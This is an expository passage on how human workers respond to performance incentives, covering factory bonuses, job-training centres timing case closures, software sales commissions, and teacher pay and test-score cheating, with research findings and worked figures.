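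Nearly all of the change came from workers whose factories normally paid them a flat hourly wage. The averages below combine different products, so the two groups' output figures can't be compared.

| Normal pay | Round | Units per hour | Defect rate | Hours in which the worker reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | Baseline | 67.8 | 1.90% | 7.9% |
| Flat wage | Thank-you letter | 89.4 | 2.37% | 51.1% |
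| Flat wage | Bonus | 117.1 | 3.16% | 87.1% |
| Piece rate | Baseline | 568.1 | 0.13% | 14.6% |
| Piece rate | Thank-you letter | 575.5 | 0.12% | 23.2% |
| Piece rate | Bonus | 594.7 | 0.13% | 30.5% |

Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. In their version of the model, speeding up becomes harder at an increasing rate, so the same bonus adds less output and reduces quality less when a worker is already fast. The journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), likewise reports a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage.

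That comparison is weaker than the one between the two letters, because the researchers could not randomly assign workers to factories. Three of the four piece-rate sessions took place at one firm, on one task. In the baseline round, the defect rate was about fourteen times higher in the flat-wage jobs, perhaps because wedging a component into a clock is harder to get wrong than packing a box. The piece-rate workers also reached the bonus target in fewer than a third of their hours, so some of them may have thought it wasn't worth the effort.

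The employers may still have gained from the bonus. The researchers did not study profits, but they found that output net of defects rose in every version of their analysis. This fits the model, in which a moderate bonus can be worthwhile even though it lowers quality somewhat. Whether this bonus was worthwhile depends on how much a badly packed clock costs the firm.

### What the factory workers knew

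Hong and colleagues say the workers knew quality was important. They did not ask the workers, but ignorance probably doesn't explain the extra mistakes. Every worker did the same job under both letters, and those who had the bonus first had a defect rate not significantly different from their baseline once it ended. A worker who hadn't known that labels should go on straight would not have started placing them properly again when the bonus stopped.

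The bonus letter could still have changed what the workers thought their managers wanted that day. These factories sometimes offered similar bonuses in peak seasons, when they needed people to work harder. A packer might reasonably have concluded that this was a rush and that her managers would accept a few more mistakes to get the boxes out. She would have known that defects were bad, but not how many extra boxes would make up for one, since that information was not in the letter.

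Other evidence suggests that paying for quantity is less likely to reduce quality when someone can observe it. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, in which a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality on tasks where managers could observe it. They also cite an experiment in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees, the academics who assess submitted papers, to send in their reports on time. The referees worked faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before. Their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their identities, became slightly shorter. People in both studies had the same understanding of good work as anyone else in their job, and they maintained quality where someone could connect the work with them.

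### Envelope packers who took more care

Workers who are new to an employer have to guess how closely it checks their work. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) studied such workers, whom a temporary employment agency had hired for two days in Chicago to prepare a charity's fundraising letters. Each worker matched a letter to an address label, read the letter to see what else belonged in the envelope, and packed the envelope. The worker then looked up the address in a long list, to make sure that no household would get two letters, and filled in a record.

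The researchers randomly assigned 35 workers to a flat wage of $9 an hour and 31 to $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. A supervisor told everyone that packing the envelopes correctly was very important. The supervisors collected envelopes every hour but records only at the end of the day, which gave workers the impression that the records would be checked less closely than the number of envelopes. Research assistants later checked the work without knowing how each worker had been paid.

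The workers earning 20 cents an envelope packed slightly fewer than the other group, 13 an hour against 14, a difference that could easily be chance. They also made far fewer recording errors, 0.20 per envelope against 0.49. The simple prediction was that they would pack more envelopes and skimp on the records. Since the records took time, these workers gave up envelopes that would have earned them money.

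Critical errors, such as sending Mr Smith a letter addressed to Mr Jones, fell from 0.034 per envelope under the flat wage to 0.003. This drop is weaker evidence than the recording errors. One worker could account for much of it, since the flat-wage figures vary about as much as they would if a single worker had made a critical error on nearly every envelope. A test that used only the workers' ranks, which limits the influence of any such worker, still found a difference. When the researchers allowed for age, education and other characteristics, the estimated difference was larger but only marginally significant.

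Al-Ubaydli and colleagues explain the result by what the pay scheme suggested to workers about their employer. An employer who pays by the envelope has to count envelopes, so a worker who doesn't know her employer may infer that it can probably spot her mistakes too, and take more care over both quantity and quality. A flat wage suggests an employer who can check very little. In their model, the workers' inference is correct because employers who are good at checking choose piece rates and the others choose flat wages.

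They tested this reasoning with students at the University of California, San Diego, who played managers and workers in a game for money. A quarter of the managers could always detect low quality, and the rest never could. A worker on a piece rate who produced a large quantity earned 20 points if the quality was also high. If the quality was low, she earned 40 points under a manager who couldn't detect it and 10 under one who could.

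In some sessions a computer chose the pay scheme at random, so workers could learn nothing about the manager from a piece rate. Letting quality slip was then worth 32.5 points on average (three-quarters of 40 plus a quarter of 10), and most workers did so. In the other sessions the managers chose. Those who couldn't check quality almost never offered a piece rate, because they lost 40 points by doing so. A worker who was offered one could therefore expect her manager to catch her if she let quality slip. With players keeping the same role throughout, average quality under a piece rate, on a scale from 1 to 2, was 1.2 when the computer chose and 1.8 when the managers did. Under flat pay, it was 1.5 when the computer chose and 1.3 when the managers did.

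The envelope packers on piece rates also earned more, about $10.60 an hour at the usual pace, and might have taken more care out of gratitude. To test this, the researchers offered another group between $9 and $18 an hour and told them on arrival that they would get the full $18. These workers made somewhat fewer recording errors than a flat-wage group, 0.33 against 0.52, but the difference was not significant after the same adjustments. Gratitude for the piece-rate workers' much smaller raise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but it could explain part of it, since the comparison included only 55 people.

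The laboratory game shows that beliefs about checking can reverse the effect of a piece rate, but nobody recorded what the packers in Chicago believed, so we can't tell whether this happened there. The researchers' theory also predicts that a piece rate will raise output, but the piece rate did not.

Even so, the theory helps to reconcile the Chicago and Fujian results. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues point out that workers would need long experience of an employer to be sure that its checks were weak, and a two-day job can't provide that. The Chinese factory workers had such experience, so they learned nothing new about inspection from a bonus offered by managers they already knew.

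The Chicago workers all heard the same instructions, and anyone who could read and write could easily keep the records. Yet those on the flat wage made about one recording error for every two envelopes, so telling them what the charity wanted was not enough to get careful records. The piece rate added nothing to those instructions. If the researchers are right, it changed only the workers' estimate of their chance of being caught.

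### Attention and effort

A bonus can also work by drawing people's attention to one part of a job. Accounting researchers distinguish between its *effort-inducing* effect, which comes from paying more for additional work, and its *attention-directing* effect, which comes from showing workers which part of the job matters. In the model, a bonus works only through the money. A real packer who learns that her managers will count her boxes every hour may start watching the count and stop looking at the labels before she has worked out what she could earn.

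The factory experiment can't separate these effects, because the bonus letter announced an hourly count, a target and a payment, while the thank-you letter contained none of them. A letter with the count and the target but no payment would have helped. The order of the rounds provides weak evidence that remembering the target didn't raise output by itself. Workers on a flat wage who got the thank-you letter after seeing the target in the bonus round produced 16 per cent above their baseline, while those who got the thank-you letter first produced 22 per cent above theirs. However, the workers who had seen the target also knew that the bonus had just ended, which may have lowered their output.

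Harris, Majerczyk and Newman (2018), in *An examination of how the effort-inducing property of incentive compensation influences performance*, separated the effect of paying for performance from the effect of directing attention to it, in an experiment on a task with both quantity and quality. Paying for quality improved it more than directing attention to it did, but paying for quantity raised quantity no more than directing attention to it did. The conference abstract *Attention-Getting and/or Effort-Inducing?*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the study, adds that attention improved whichever part of the task it was directed to, and that both effects could spill over to the unpaid part. If this holds outside the laboratory, some employers who pay for quantity could get the same output by telling workers that it is being counted.

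Paying for every part of a job can also gain an employer less because workers' attention is limited. *Compensation or Feedback* (Christ, Emett and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people whose pay depended on several parts of a task divided their attention among them. Performance could be better when the employer paid for one part and gave feedback on the other. An employer can use feedback this way to protect the unpaid part of a job without weakening the bonus, but has to measure that part to give feedback on it. Outside the laboratory, feedback may work partly by making workers think they are being monitored.

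A packer paid for quantity may put labels on crooked out of self-interest, because she has decided that mistakes won't hurt her, or out of inattention, because she is watching the count so closely that she has stopped noticing the labels. In either case she knows how a label should look, and she need not have come to see the count as the purpose of the job, which would be surrogation. A reminder about labels, with the bonus and inspections unchanged, should help the inattentive packer but make little difference to the self-interested one.

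## Job-training centres and software salespeople: choosing when results are counted

Employees who can influence the date of a result have a way to game the measure that was not open to a packer in Fujian, who could raise her hourly count only by working faster or less carefully. Employers usually add up results over a quarter or a year and then start again from zero. If the reward for one more result depends on the employee's total so far, the same result can earn more or less depending on the period in which it is counted. This happens when a bonus depends on reaching a threshold or when the rate of commission rises with sales.

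Suppose a software saleswoman earns 5 per cent on the first $500,000 she sells in a quarter and 10 per cent on everything above it. By late March she has sold $500,000. A customer is willing to sign a $200,000 contract in April, but she expects too few other sales next quarter to reach the higher rate, so the contract would earn her $10,000 then. If he signs by 31 March, it will earn her $20,000. She offers him 20 per cent off to sign by that date. She earns $16,000 on the $160,000 contract, $6,000 more than if she had waited, while her employer gives up $40,000 of revenue. She would gain from any discount below 50 per cent.

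She would do the opposite, and ask a willing customer to wait, if a poor quarter were ending and she expected a good one next. If her commission rate were constant, she would have no reason to change the timing of a sale, except to get her money sooner.

### Standards for training centres

The US Congress created a job-training programme in 1982 through the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). The boundary for counting its results was the end of the programme year, on 30 June. More than 620 local centres trained poor people for work and had wide discretion over whom they admitted and how they taught them. The Act required the Labor Department to measure each centre's "return on investment in human capital", meaning how much more its trainees earned than they would have without training, set against the cost.

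Nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without training, and a good estimate takes years. An experiment at 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million (Courty and Marschke, 2003, *Making Government Accountable*). The department therefore relied on quicker measures. The most important was the employment rate at termination, the share of people leaving the programme during the year who had a job on the day their centre closed their case. This measure counted trainees as successes even if they would have found work anyway or already had the same job when they arrived.

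Courty and Marschke (2011), in *The JTPA Incentive System*, explain how the department set the standard each centre had to meet. It started from a rate that about three-quarters of centres would have exceeded over the previous two years, then adjusted it for local conditions and the people each centre enrolled. In one worked example, the adjustment lowered a national figure of 62.4 per cent to 56.6 for a centre in an area of high unemployment with many trainees on welfare. The states decided how to reward success. Georgia, for example, paid the whole award to any centre that met its standards, while Illinois paid more for exceeding them, up to a limit.

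Awards averaged 7 per cent of a centre's budget, and the largest came to nearly 60 per cent. Centres could pay part of the money to staff, but in one survey of 30 centres, only three administrators reported doing so. Courty and Marschke suggest other reasons for wanting an award. It brought a bigger budget and professional recognition, and local mayors cited it as a success in fighting poverty. Staff who cared mainly about their clients would also have wanted the money, because it paid for more training.

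### Ninety days to close a case

Under the programme that preceded JTPA, centres could close a case whenever they liked. Some kept people enrolled for two or three years after last seeing them, which kept failures out of the figures. JTPA required a centre to close a case once the trainee had gone 90 days without services. The department wanted to give centres some time to find people jobs without letting them hide failures indefinitely.

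Courty and Marschke compared the dates on which centres closed cases with the dates on which trainees held jobs. On average, if a trainee had a job when training ended, the centre closed her case that day. If she found a job during the next 90 days, the centre closed the case as soon as she started work, and if she found none, it waited until day 90. This schedule maximises the recorded employment rate. Waiting after a trainee had found work was risky, because about a quarter of those who had a job when they left the programme no longer had the same one three months later.

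In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2011), edited by James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and colleagues, Courty and Marschke report that the choice of date raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 per cent. Some of that increase may not be gaming. A centre that kept a case open while it helped someone find work was using the 90 days as the department had intended.

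The year-end figures are harder to explain innocently. Centres kept unemployed trainees on their books for up to 90 days, so on 30 June they still had some who had finished training without finding a job. They could close those cases at once or leave them for the next year. Suppose a centre faces a standard of 60 per cent, has closed 100 cases during the year and still has 20 unemployed trainees on its books. Its best choice depends on how many of the 100 had jobs.

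| Employed among the first 100 | Unemployed cases to close on 30 June | Final employment rate | Cases left for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | 62.5% | 0 |
| 65 | 8 | 60.2% | 12 |
| 55 | 20 | 45.8% | 0 |

The first centre can close every case and still meet the standard. The second can close only eight without falling below it. The third has already missed its award, so it closes all 20 and starts the new year without them.

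Courty and Marschke found that centres behaved much like this. Among people who finished training in the last three months of the year, unemployed trainees had their cases closed sooner if their centre was doing either very well or very badly against the standard. A weak local job market might explain why struggling centres gave up on people early, but not why the most successful centres did the same. Trainees' need for help would not explain the pattern either, since it does not depend on how close their centre is to an award.

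Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, concluded that moving dates on paper damaged the programme's real goal, and did not just distort figures that an informed official could discount. The centres that timed exits most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, and people who trained that month gained less from it. Courty and Marschke infer that managing files took staff time away from training. The comparison between centres is weak evidence for this, because a badly run centre might both game its figures and teach poorly. The June results are better evidence, though people who train in June may differ from those who train at other times.

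In 1988 the department began to replace these measures with measures of how trainees were doing three months after they left. In 1994 Courty and Marschke surveyed training centres about the change. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered said case managers had started to monitor trainees during those three months. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing, and case managers pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. All the administrators said they had no contact with trainees after the third month. Help with childcare may well keep someone in work, but the third month mattered only because the department measured outcomes then.

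### Short-run measures and long-run gains

Even if every centre had reported its dates honestly, the programme's performance measures would have been severely distorted, in the multitask model's sense. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in an earlier paper also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that these short-run measures were only weakly related to the programme's long-run effects on employment and earnings, and sometimes related in the wrong direction.

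One reason is that the measures recorded how well people were doing, while the programme was supposed to improve how they did. A skilled worker between jobs may find work quickly whether or not the centre helps. Someone with little education may benefit a good deal from training and still be out of work when her case closes. The benefits can also come slowly, if training helps her learn more in later jobs.

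Comparing each person's earnings before and after training doesn't solve the problem. People tend to enter training just after their earnings have dropped, often because they have lost a job. Economists call this drop the Ashenfelter dip. Many of these people would have recovered without help, so even a useless programme can look effective.

Officials also misjudged which measures were harmful. They dropped a measure of cost per trainee placed in work because they thought it discouraged long courses. According to Courty and Marschke's chapter in the book that Heckman and colleagues edited, centres then offered more classroom vocational training, as intended, but this produced the smallest earnings gains of the main kinds of training. The cost measure had kept centres from offering more of an expensive service that did little good.

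Like the officials, a caseworker could know that the programme was meant to raise trainees' long-term earnings and still have no way of telling which of her trainees had benefited. But she could see the employment rate every month. A worker in that position may follow the measure partly because it is the only evidence she has.

### Caseworkers who preferred the hardest cases

Critics of JTPA expected its standards to lead to creaming, or choosing the easiest cases, which Blau had observed at an employment office. Because the employment rate was an average, a centre that wanted only to maximise it would have done best by admitting just its most promising applicant.

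*What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) tested this with data on all the applicants to one training centre over two years. Contrary to the critics' fears, caseworkers preferred the least employable applicants, even though the centre's rewards favoured the most employable. The staff presumably knew about the performance standards, but another goal mattered more to them when they decided whom to admit.

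The rewards may have been too weak to change the caseworkers' minds. An award went to the centre as a whole, so a caseworker who admitted someone hard to place lost little personally. The department also offset part of the penalty by adjusting the standards. In the worked example above, a centre whose share of trainees on welfare was ten percentage points higher had a standard nearly three points lower. In 1988, nine of the 16 states that Courty and Marschke examined went further and rewarded centres for enrolling groups such as school dropouts and older workers.

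Centres did respond when rewards of this kind changed. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008) found that when the rules made enrolling a particular group more valuable, centres enrolled more of its members, including those less likely to perform well. Admissions across the programme therefore depended on more than the caseworkers' preference for hard cases.

The caseworkers' attitude may not have been typical either, since the study covered only one centre. In the 2011 book, Heckman and Smith studied how people entered JTPA and concluded that creaming was an important feature of the programme, though eligibility rules, applicants' own choices and their knowledge of the programme also affected who took part. The single-centre study still shows that a measure with money attached need not determine what people do, even in an organisation where others are gaming it.

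It is less clear whose goal the caseworkers were following. Barnow and Smith say the government has two goals for such programmes, to raise earnings and to serve people who are hard to serve. A caseworker who admitted the least employable applicant may have served the second goal better than the standards did. She may also have been following the ethic of social work, which would have led her to choose the same applicant even if Congress had never mentioned the hard to serve.

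The two explanations imply different choices when the neediest applicant would gain very little from training. A caseworker guided by the return on investment would turn him away, while one guided by need would still want to admit him. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found that creaming had only small effects on the programme's efficiency, which suggests that a caseworker could usually favour the neediest without reducing total earnings by much.

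### Software deals and the end of the quarter

Software salespeople have a larger personal stake in when a sale is counted. Companies that sell complicated systems to other businesses may spend years on one sale, and much of the salesperson's income depends on commission. Kwak (2014), who had worked at two such companies, calls the commission plan "just about the most important thing to any red-blooded salesperson" in *The Cost of Comp Plans*.

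Commission rates typically rise steeply with sales in the quarter. In an example from a blog post, *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013), a salesperson earns 2 per cent on $100,000 of software sold in a quarter, 8 per cent on $1 million and 25 per cent on $8 million. Closing four equal deals in one quarter therefore pays much more than closing one in each of four quarters. The sales total also resets every quarter, so a salesperson with a large deal nearly ready is never far from a cutoff that could affect the commission on it.

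*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a leading vendor with a plan of this kind. According to Kwak, the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. Salespeople bunched their deals into the same quarter, as the plan encouraged. They also accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them financially. Larkin estimates that the resulting mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue.

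Larkin attributes the lost revenue to the commission plan, and he tested whether deliberate price discrimination by the vendor could explain the pattern instead. Customers' timing could also lead to low prices near a deadline. Business customers may know that software companies give discounts late in the quarter, and the most price-conscious may wait for them. The company might even welcome this, as a way to charge other customers more. But Larkin's comparison is based on the salesperson's own incentive to close in a particular quarter, which a customer would not usually know.

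Steep commissions may also make people sell more, which could offset some or all of that loss. But Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) reports that when a Fortune 500 company removed its sales quotas, which work as thresholds, sales rose by $1 million a month. The rise may have had other causes, but it at least suggests that a firm should test what its thresholds achieve.

In 1998, the economist Paul Oyer had found signs of similar behaviour across many firms. Customers using up their annual budgets could also cause a December peak in sales, so Oyer compared otherwise similar companies whose financial years ended on different dates. Their sales varied more at the end of the financial year, when firms calculate salespeople's bonuses, than in the middle. Courty and Marschke point out that salespeople may have changed either when they reported sales or when they worked hardest. Larkin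 had the price of each deal, so he could estimate what the timing cost.

### Planning and aims

Both groups knew exactly when their results would count. To profit from the end of a quarter, a salesperson has to know her running total, forecast the next quarter and judge how large a discount will get a customer to buy sooner. To choose the right number of cases to close on 30 June, a training centre had to consider its employment rate, its standard and its stock of unemployed trainees together. People who can do this can follow a complicated assigned objective closely, at least when the rules are explicit and feedback is regular.

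Some of the precision may have taken little thought, however. An office could follow most of the 90-day schedule by closing the file when a trainee started a job and otherwise waiting for the last day. Only the year-end adjustments clearly required someone to keep track of the standard. Courty and Marschke argue that staff gradually came to understand the measures better than the officials who had designed them, because staff worked with the measures every day. Their results are also averages, so a few careful administrators might account for much of the pattern.

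The salespeople seem fairly clearly to have acted for personal gain. Someone who gives a customer a $40,000 discount to earn another $6,000 herself can hardly think that the discount is the purpose of her job. She might believe that the company wants deals this quarter at almost any price, since it designed a plan that rewards them, but that wouldn't explain why she asks a willing customer to wait until the next quarter when the plan rewards delay. We can't tell from the sales records whether she thought of either decision as cheating.

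The training centres are harder to interpret, because most of the award money went into training. An administrator who held back twelve files on 30 June may have wanted recognition for herself or money for the hard cases her caseworkers kept admitting, and her records would look the same either way.

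## Teachers paid or judged by test scores

The employment rate that the training centres reported had little to do with how much their trainees gained. A school test is a better measure, because it captures some of what children have learned. This makes it harder to tell whether a teacher who raises scores is gaming the test. She may be teaching more, spending more lesson time on what the test covers and less on everything else, or changing the children's answers after the test.

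Holmstrom and Milgrom introduced their model with the example of teachers. Opponents of test-based pay in the United States feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and spend less time on children's speaking and writing. Campbell also expected tests to narrow teaching and the scores to become less informative. He thought tests could be a good guide to a school's achievements as long as its teachers aimed at general competence. *Score inflation* is a rise in scores that exceeds any rise in the knowledge the tests are meant to measure.

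Teaching can suffer even when test scores still show which children know more. An Education Next article gives the example of a testing programme that leads every school to spend three weeks on test preparation. The scores remain comparable because all the children have had the same practice, but the schools have lost three weeks of class time.

### The Texarkana contract

Campbell took his own school example from a *performance contracting* experiment around 1970 in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border. Outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each child's test score rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to particular questions on the final test, until an outside evaluator found out.

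The contractors replied that they had done what the contract asked, because the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. If they meant this, they understood the goal only as a test score. Their defence has some weight because the contract tied their pay to the score. But they offered it after the evaluator had exposed them, and people who sell teaching can hardly have thought that a school wanted its pupils to memorise a list of answers. Campbell reports that most people found the episode scandalous but still disagreed about whether it was acceptable for a contractor to coach children on similar questions from other tests.

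He had also heard rumours of subtler methods in programmes for disadvantaged children. Staff could give the first test in a way that kept scores low, or admit only the children who scored lowest on it. Some of those children would have had a bad day and would score higher next time without any teaching, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

The research organisation RAND (1971) reviewed eight contracting programmes, including Texarkana's, and was more favourable. Children in these classrooms seemed more self-reliant and more interested in learning. This is only an impression, but it concerns traits the contractors were not paid to improve.

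### Prizes for teachers in western Kenya

One way to detect score inflation is to give children a second test that carries no rewards or penalties. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a trial that did this. In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from 100 similar schools. The other 50 served as the comparison group.

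The prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket worth $26 to a suit worth $51, or 21 to 43 per cent of a typical month's salary. A school could win by having high average scores on the government's district exams or by improving its scores, and all its teachers in grades 4 to 8 received the same prize. Nearly half of the 50 schools won a prize.

To discourage teachers from pushing weak pupils out, the charity counted every child enrolled at the start. It gave any child who missed the exam 15 marks out of 100 in most subjects, less than guessing would earn on average, and zero in English.

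By the second year, the schools with prizes were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the prize formula. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a child from the 50th percentile to the 54th.) About two-thirds of this came from getting more children to sit the exam. A typical child who sat it scored 38 marks, while an absent child counted as about 13 on average across the seven subjects. Persuading one more child to sit it therefore added about 25 marks, even if the child had learned nothing new. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, and one standard deviation was 12.2 marks, so the contribution from participation was

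0.07 × 25.1 / 12.2 = 0.14 standard deviations

Children who sat the exam scored only 1.66 marks more because of the programme. They made up 59 per cent of those counted, so better marks contributed

0.59 × 1.66 / 12.2 = 0.08 standard deviations

Participation rose because teachers got more of the already enrolled children to take the exam, for which families had to pay about $2. The dropout rate did not change, so the increase did not serve the charity's purpose.

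The rise of 1.66 marks is 0.14 standard deviations and is only marginally significant. On a separate exam that the charity wrote and that did not affect the prizes, the schools with prizes did no better than the others (−0.02). This looks like score inflation, but the two estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them is not statistically significant.

Other details point towards coaching. The government exams were almost entirely multiple choice, and teachers running preparation sessions told children never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. The charity's second-year exam mostly asked children to fill in the answer. Its English paper included a few harder multiple-choice questions. Children in schools with prizes gained more on these than on the fill-in questions, but there were only four such questions, against 70 fill-in ones.

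Before the programme, teachers in the area missed about a fifth of school days. The prizes did not improve teachers' attendance or lead them to set more homework, but they did hold more exam-preparation sessions outside normal hours. By the second year, headmasters in schools with prizes were 7.4 percentage points more likely to report such sessions. The extra work was all aimed at the exam, a narrower response than the charity had hoped for. Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that other teaching got worse, so the effect was milder than the multitask problem, in which rewarded work displaces other work.

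When the prizes stopped, participation returned to normal and the advantage on the formula disappeared. Marks on the government exam were still slightly higher, but not significantly so. Many children had left the sample by then, and the data are consistent with the gains having lasted fully or not at all.

Glewwe and colleagues also cite Daniel Koretz's estimate that scores in a Kentucky programme rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test.

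### What the Kenyan teachers understood

Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils reported no increase. The teachers evidently knew what the charity wanted to hear, so they must have had some idea that it cared about everyday teaching as well as the exam.

Teachers understood the prize rules less well. The first award ceremony showed that some had not realised that absent pupils and dropouts reduced their chances of winning. The programme's effect on scores under the prize formula then rose from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second. Teachers had learned how the measure worked, and there is no reason to think that their idea of the charity's goal had changed.

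A teacher who ran extra sessions may still have thought she was doing her job well. Results in Kenya's primary leaving exam decide which secondary school a child can attend, if any, and newspapers print them on the front page. Parents had good reason to want the coaching. Glewwe and colleagues consider such coaching socially wasteful if it raises only scores, because a child who wins a limited school place through better exam technique takes it from another child. But that judgement concerns the whole education system, and a village teacher could understand it and still put her own pupils first.

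### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

Seven years later, a much larger trial in India found broader gains. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, teachers could earn a bonus based on their own pupils' improvement in maths and language. In another 100, the bonus depended on improvement across the school. The remaining 100 had no bonus.

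In the first year, the bonus was 500 rupees for every percentage point of improvement in average scores beyond the first five. A teacher whose class improved by 12 points received 3,500 rupees, just under half a typical month's salary. The researchers set the rate so that the average bonus would be about 3 per cent of annual salary, or a little over a third of a month's. Teams from outside the school gave the tests and checked the children's identities, and markers graded the papers at a central location. A child who took the first test but missed the last counted as having made no progress.

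After two years, children in the schools with bonuses were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. Muralidharan and Sundararaman looked for signs of coaching and found few. The improvement was about as large on new questions as on those repeated from an earlier test. It was also similar on multiple-choice and other questions, except in language in the second year, when it was larger on multiple choice. Roughly 30 per cent of the questions were *conceptual*, meaning they tested a textbook skill in an unfamiliar way, and the children improved on these as much as on standard exercises.

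The children were also ahead by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies, for which their teachers received no bonus. One teacher usually taught every subject to a grade, so teachers could easily have taken time from these two. The researchers found that the children's progress in maths and language accounted for the whole advantage. They conclude that the teachers did nothing different in science or social studies, and that the children did better mainly because they could read better. The bonus for maths and language had therefore helped other subjects, as can happen in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

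As in Kenya, attendance did not change. Classroom observers saw no difference in teaching either, but teachers' own accounts differed considerably.

| What teachers reported doing before the tests | With bonus | Without bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Any special preparation | 64% | 32% |
| Extra homework | 42% | 20% |
| Practice tests | 30% | 14% |
| Attention to weaker children | 20% | 7% |
| Classes outside school hours | 16% | 5% |

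The Kenyan interviews are a reason to distrust such answers. In India, however, pupils made more progress if their teachers reported giving extra classes or practice tests, and an observer who visited during school hours would have missed an evening class.

*Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011), a working paper on the same programme, reports that children who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in maths and 0.35 in language. Their teachers were still earning bonuses, so these figures do not show how much of the gain would last if the bonuses stopped.

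### Why the two trials differ

The difference in the tests probably matters most. In Kenya, the prizes depended on existing government exams, which rewarded memory and good guessing. Muralidharan and Sundararaman commissioned a new test for their trial, and its conceptual questions counted towards the bonus. A teacher who drilled only textbook exercises would have given up marks on almost a third of the test. Progress on the conceptual questions is therefore a sign of a well-designed measure, but it does not show that teachers worked on anything unrewarded. Only the results in science and social studies bear on that.

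Muralidharan and Sundararaman put more weight on how little teaching took place before the bonus. A national survey had found a quarter of Indian teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half actively teaching. When a teacher is doing so little, a bonus can get her to do more without taking time from anything valuable. This may well explain why the bonus did no harm, but it does not explain the contrast with Kenya, where absence was about as common. If teachers in two trials in New York and Tennessee were already working near their limit, that might help explain why performance pay had no effect on learning there.

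The formulas also created different incentives. The Kenyan scheme was a contest between schools, so a teacher at a school with no hope of a prize gained nothing from a small improvement. It also rewarded about six upper-grade teachers as a group. In India, every point above the threshold earned money, and half of the schools with bonuses rewarded teachers individually. After two years, pupils in those schools were 0.28 standard deviations ahead, compared with 0.15 where teachers shared a bonus. The gain in Kenya was 0.14, close to the Indian result for shared bonuses, so sharing may explain part of the difference between the two countries, although the tests were not the same.

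The Kenyan teachers also knew that their programme was temporary, while the Indian teachers had been led to expect that theirs would probably continue. A teacher who expects to earn a bonus for several years has more reason to teach children things they will need later.

The results from Kenya and India may differ less than they seem to. The Kenyan estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain of about a tenth of a standard deviation on the unrewarded exam, nearly as large as the gain in science in India.

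We can infer little from the Indian results about what the teachers were trying to achieve. If a test covers most of what matters and is hard to fake, a teacher who cares only about the bonus will act much like one who cares about the children. Telling the two apart requires a worse test, like the one in Kenya.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In Kenya, teachers at one school conspired with exam monitors to help pupils cheat, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman found two cases of cheating in India. To find out how common cheating is, Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, developed a way to detect unreported cases in the Chicago public schools. They had every answer that children in grades 3 to 7 gave on a multiple-choice test of reading and maths from 1993 to 2000.

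Their method relies on two signs. One is a large gain that does not last, since changing a child's answers does not teach the child anything. They ranked each class by its gain this year, g, and by the same children's gain the following year, h, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

g² + (1 − h)²

A class that ranks at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next scores 1.71. If the children had really learned more in the first year and then made average progress, the class would score only 1.15.

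The other sign is a strange pattern of answers. Someone changing answers in a hurry may correct the same run of questions on many sheets, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also checked whether answers across the class were unusually alike, whether the similarities were concentrated in certain questions, and whether children got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

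Strange answers and large temporary gains in test scores can each have an innocent cause. Across most classes the two were only weakly related, but large temporary gains were much more common among classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating by teachers or administrators, which they estimate affected at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year.

They tested the method by altering real answer sheets. When they corrected six answers for half the students in a class, the method detected the cheating less than 60 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged good teachers with similar improvements as cheats only 2 per cent of the time. The true rate of cheating is therefore probably higher than the estimate.

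In 2002, the school district ran a stronger check by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision a few weeks after the ordinary test. Jacob and Levitt used the method to choose most of these classrooms in advance, as they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). The table gives average gains since the previous spring, in points on the test's standard scale.

| Classrooms | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
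|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

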